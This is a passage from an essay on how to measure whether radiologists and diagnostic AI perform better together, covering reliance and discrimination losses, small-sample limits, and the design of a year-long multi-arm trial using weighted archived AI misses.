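Radiologists who know that they are in a study may search more carefully, or less carefully because no patient depends on them, so it is harder to say which side gains. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34% of women when the researchers set no limit, compared with a clinical target of 10%. The radiologists knew that no woman would actually be recalled, and they may have expected a high share of cancers. Readers who flag this many cases have high sensitivity but low specificity, so the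 effect on the comparison depends on how the study weighs the two.

Picking the better member after seeing the results biases the comparison against the combination. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each have a true accuracy of 85% and make independent errors. On a test of 200 films, chance typically shifts each score by 2 or 3 percentage points, and the higher of the two scores averages about 86.4%. A combination with a true accuracy of 86% is better than either member, but on average it would score slightly below whichever member scored higher. On a test of 50 films, the higher score averages about 87.8%.

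This could matter in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, because some of the studies it covers used as few as 15 images. They weighted studies by how much participants varied, not by how many images were used, so an AI score based on 15 images can count as heavily as one based on 500. The remedy is to pick the better member on one set of films and compare on another.

Martin took a similar precaution when asking which radiologists gain most from AI. A radiologist who happens to read a film badly without AI will look both unskilled and greatly helped by AI. So Martin measured each radiologist's skill on all patients except the one used to measure the gain.

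### Information available and information used

Even a fair comparison doesn't show whether a combination failed because the two readings left no room for improvement or because the radiologist used them badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these explanations by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both readings. This decision-maker knows how often each reader is right in such cases and always picks the answer with the better expected result, though that answer can still be wrong.

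They compare four scores, which are easiest to follow using the original AI in the 1,000-film example. The radiologist and that AI disagreed on 150 films. The AI was right on 100 of them and the radiologist on 50. Suppose 50 of the 150 films have a recognisable cause of AI error, such as surgical staples, and the radiologist is right on 30 of those and the AI on 20. On the other 100, the AI is right on 80 and the radiologist on 20.

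| Score | How it arises | Films right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the better member, here the AI | 900 |
| Benchmark | Follow the radiologist on films with a recognisable cause, and the AI on the rest | 910 |
| Benchmark at the radiologist's own rate of reliance | Follow the AI in 85 disagreements, choosing the best 85 | 901 |
| Actual result | Follow the AI in 85 disagreements, chosen by the radiologist | 895 |

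The gap between baseline and benchmark is ten films here, the most that anyone could gain by combining the two readings. The radiologist ended up 15 films short of the benchmark. The radiologist lost nine of these by following the AI in 85 disagreements when the ideal number was 100, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other six are discrimination loss, because the radiologist followed the AI on the wrong films. Telling the radiologist to trust the AI more would address only the reliance loss.

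When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, they found different reasons for the disappointing results. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have beaten the AI alone, so the participants had almost no chance of showing complementarity. In an experiment by Bansal and others with questions from a law school admission test, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but captured only a small part of the possible gain. Most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People also relied on the AI too much, as the original researchers had suspected, but this accounted for little of the shortfall.

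The benchmark is hard to estimate because every chest film is different. If researchers treat each film as unique, the "ideal" decision-maker knows the answer to each one and, in the example, gets 950 films right instead of 910. Guo and colleagues use this as an upper estimate. For a lower estimate, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and test those choices on cases they had set aside. With a few hundred films, the two estimates could be far apart.

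Another problem is that a radiologist who knows something nobody recorded, such as what the referring doctor said on the phone, could beat the benchmark. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that the benchmark is an upper limit only if it includes all the relevant information the person had. A study therefore has to record what information the radiologists had, as well as the readings and correct answers needed for Campagner and colleagues' eight patterns.

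### What a short or small study can't detect

Radiologists in a one-day study have no time to become complacent or lose skill. If Bainbridge was right that these problems develop with automation, such a study overstates how well radiologists and the software perform together in the long run. If radiologists learn over several months when to distrust the software, the study understates it.

Researchers can look for changes within a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six radiology studies with 27 to 100 cases per session to do this. But looking within a session can't reveal a change that takes months.

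*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a longer design, in which readers at two sites read chest films at ten points over three months. The researchers tracked how often readers agreed with the AI, as a possible sign of automation bias. They calculated that they needed 18 films each time, or 180 per reader. As in the clot study, a rise in agreement could mean that readers were learning or that they were deferring to the AI. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) adds that changes in opposite directions can leave average agreement nearly the same.

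A study of this size also contains too few AI errors to show precisely how often radiologists catch them. Suppose radiologists read 200 films, half of them with a finding, using an AI with 95% sensitivity, so that the AI misses five findings. If a radiologist catches three of the five, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 88%.

A study can be large enough for its main purpose and still be too small to measure complementarity. The company AZmed calculated that it needed at least 13 films with each abnormality to test the AUC of its chest X-ray software, according to *Evaluation of the Performance of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Algorithm*. Software with 95% sensitivity will most likely miss none of 13 such films.

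Small samples also make the AI's own accuracy uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, lists a sensitivity of 90% for lung cancer on chest films, based on ten cases. With nine of ten cases detected, the confidence interval is about 60% to 98%.

Adding radiologists doesn't make up for a shortage of films, because they would all be reading the same five misses. Those five may be unusually easy or unusually hard. If F is the number of films and R the number of radiologists who each read all of them, the uncertainty in the average catch rate is roughly

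variance = (variation between films) ÷ F + (variation between radiologists) ÷ R + (remaining variation) ÷ (F × R)

The table shows the result for a catch rate of 60%, assuming that the three kinds of variation are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14.

| AI misses in the study | Radiologists | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 16 percentage points |
| 5 | 50 | 14 percentage points |
| 50 | 5 | 7 percentage points |

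Adding ten times as many misses to a study cuts the error by more than half, while adding ten times as many radiologists barely reduces it. But misses are hard to collect. A study without enrichment would need 40,000 films to get 100 misses, assuming 5% prevalence and 95% sensitivity.

### A fair trial

A trial that avoids these problems would need to run for at least a year in several hospitals and have four arms. Only two of the arms would require radiologists to work in a particular way.

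| Arm | Where the readings come from |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | Radiologists assigned to work without the AI |
| Radiologist with AI | Radiologists assigned to work with it |
| AI alone | The software's output on every film, recorded silently |
| Fixed pooling rule | Calculated from the unaided readings and the silent output |

The trial should randomly assign each radiologist to read with or without AI, instead of switching the AI on and off from film to film. A radiologist who has been using AI may search less carefully when it is off, as some researchers suspect happened with the Polish endoscopists. The trial should also assign films to the two groups at random.

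Researchers have to choose the pooling rule before they see the results. Damar and Yaman did this with two simple rules, which required no extra readings. The software found 63% of nodules and masses and the physician found 33%. Counting a nodule or mass if either had marked it raised the figure to 78% but lowered specificity.

The AI and both groups of radiologists would have the patient's history and earlier films. If the software can only read images, the researchers could combine its score with the history using a formula fitted in advance, so the AI-alone arm is not at a disadvantage.

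Most of the films would come from ordinary patients, with disease as common as it normally is. Experts who haven't seen the AI's output would review every film on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, and a random sample of those on which they agreed. Without this sample, the trial would not detect the findings that both missed.

To measure how well radiologists catch AI errors, the trial also needs archived films that the same software really misread, mixed into the normal worklist. A radiologist who reads 20,000 films a year would normally see about 50 AI misses, or one film in 400. Adding 50 archived misses a year would raise the rate to about one in 200, still far below the rates in the experiments on automation bias. If each group had 20 radiologists and the archive supplied 250 such films, each film could go to four radiologists in each group. On the assumptions behind the table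 above, this would measure each group's catch rate to within about 6 percentage points.

The added films make AI errors too common, so the analysis has to give them their natural weight. If s is the AI's sensitivity on ordinary films, then

overall sensitivity = s × (share found of the findings that the AI marks) + (1 − s) × (share found of the findings that it misses)

In an invented result, s is 95%, and the AI missed half of the findings in the enriched set.

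| | Found when the AI marked it | Found when the AI missed it | Enriched set, unweighted | Natural weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 88% | 70% | 79% | 87.1% |
| Radiologist with AI | 97% | 45% | 71% | 94.4% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95.0% |

Without the weights, the AI seems to make radiologists worse, and the radiologist alone ranks first. With the weights, the AI helps the radiologist a great deal, and the AI alone is slightly ahead. The trial would need the same calculation for false alarms before it could show which arrangement is best. The column for AI misses is also worth reporting separately, because a fall over the year would be a sign of complacency even if overall sensitivity held steady.

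To test for deskilling, every radiologist in both groups would read 200 archived films without AI at the start, then a different 200 every three months. A fall from finding 80 of 100 nodules to finding 70 could easily be chance for one radiologist, but not in the average of 20. The group without AI would show whether the later films were harder. Radiologists could also read some of the archived films in their normal worklist with the AI switched off. Comparing their results on those films with their test scores would help separate lost skill from lack of effort.

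The trial should also record how long each reading took, how many CT scans followed and how much expert time the arrangement used, so that hospitals can weigh these against any gain, as Ferrario and colleagues recommend.

### Objections to the trial

The FDA advises against enriching a study with cases chosen by how the software performed on them. A company that picks the cases could bias the results, and unweighted results would be misleading whoever picked them. But the FDA acknowledges that a study in normal practice may need an impractical number of patients when disease is rare. Researchers can get around this by adding films the software is known to have misread and weighting them by how often such errors occur in practice, provided that an independent group chooses the films and the company never sees them. The FDA recommends a similar "firewall" for test films that researchers want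 to reuse.

Weighting can't correct for misses that nobody discovered, because the archive doesn't contain them. These misses are probably harder to see than the discovered ones, so the trial would overestimate how many of the AI's misses radiologists catch.

To address ethical concerns about planting errors in a hospital's worklist, the trial would alter the AI's output only for archived films, never for patients awaiting a diagnosis. Doctors already know the diagnoses for the archived films, and the trial would keep the new reports out of the patients' records. Reading 50 test films a year at a minute each would take a radiologist less than an hour. Radiologists would agree beforehand to receive test films without warning and learn afterwards which ones they were. They would know they were in a study, but with so few test films among thousands of real ones, they would be unlikely to stay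 unusually careful all year.

A more serious ethical question is what to do for patients whose radiologists work without AI and miss something the software would have found. A separate doctor could check the software's output for urgent findings after the radiologist has signed the report. This would protect patients, but radiologists who know about the check might be a little less careful.

The software version under test may also be out of date before the trial ends. Hospitals can keep one version for a year, as the hospital in Damar and Yaman's study did. If a new version comes out, researchers can run it on the stored films and recalculate the AI-alone and pooling arms within days. They can't recalculate the arm in which radiologists use AI, because the radiologists might behave differently with different output. But they could make a rough forecast by assuming that radiologists would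 catch the same share of errors with the new version as with the old one, and then check it with a small study. Findings about skill and attention may last longer than any version, because they depend more on how radiologists work than on the exact error rate.

The last objection is expense. Forty radiologists who each read 200 films in each of five sessions would produce 40,000 readings, which would cost $400,000 at the $10 per film that Agarwal and colleagues paid. Expert reviews and CT scans would add to that. A single hospital could hardly afford it, though a national health service might, especially if most of its radiology departments already pay for AI. The ordinary readings cost nothing extra because the patients need them anyway, and the films planted in the worklist would add only 2,000 readings, or about $20,000. A hospital with little money could start with the planted films and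 learn whether its radiologists catch the AI's errors, but it would not learn whether they can still read as well without the AI as they used to.
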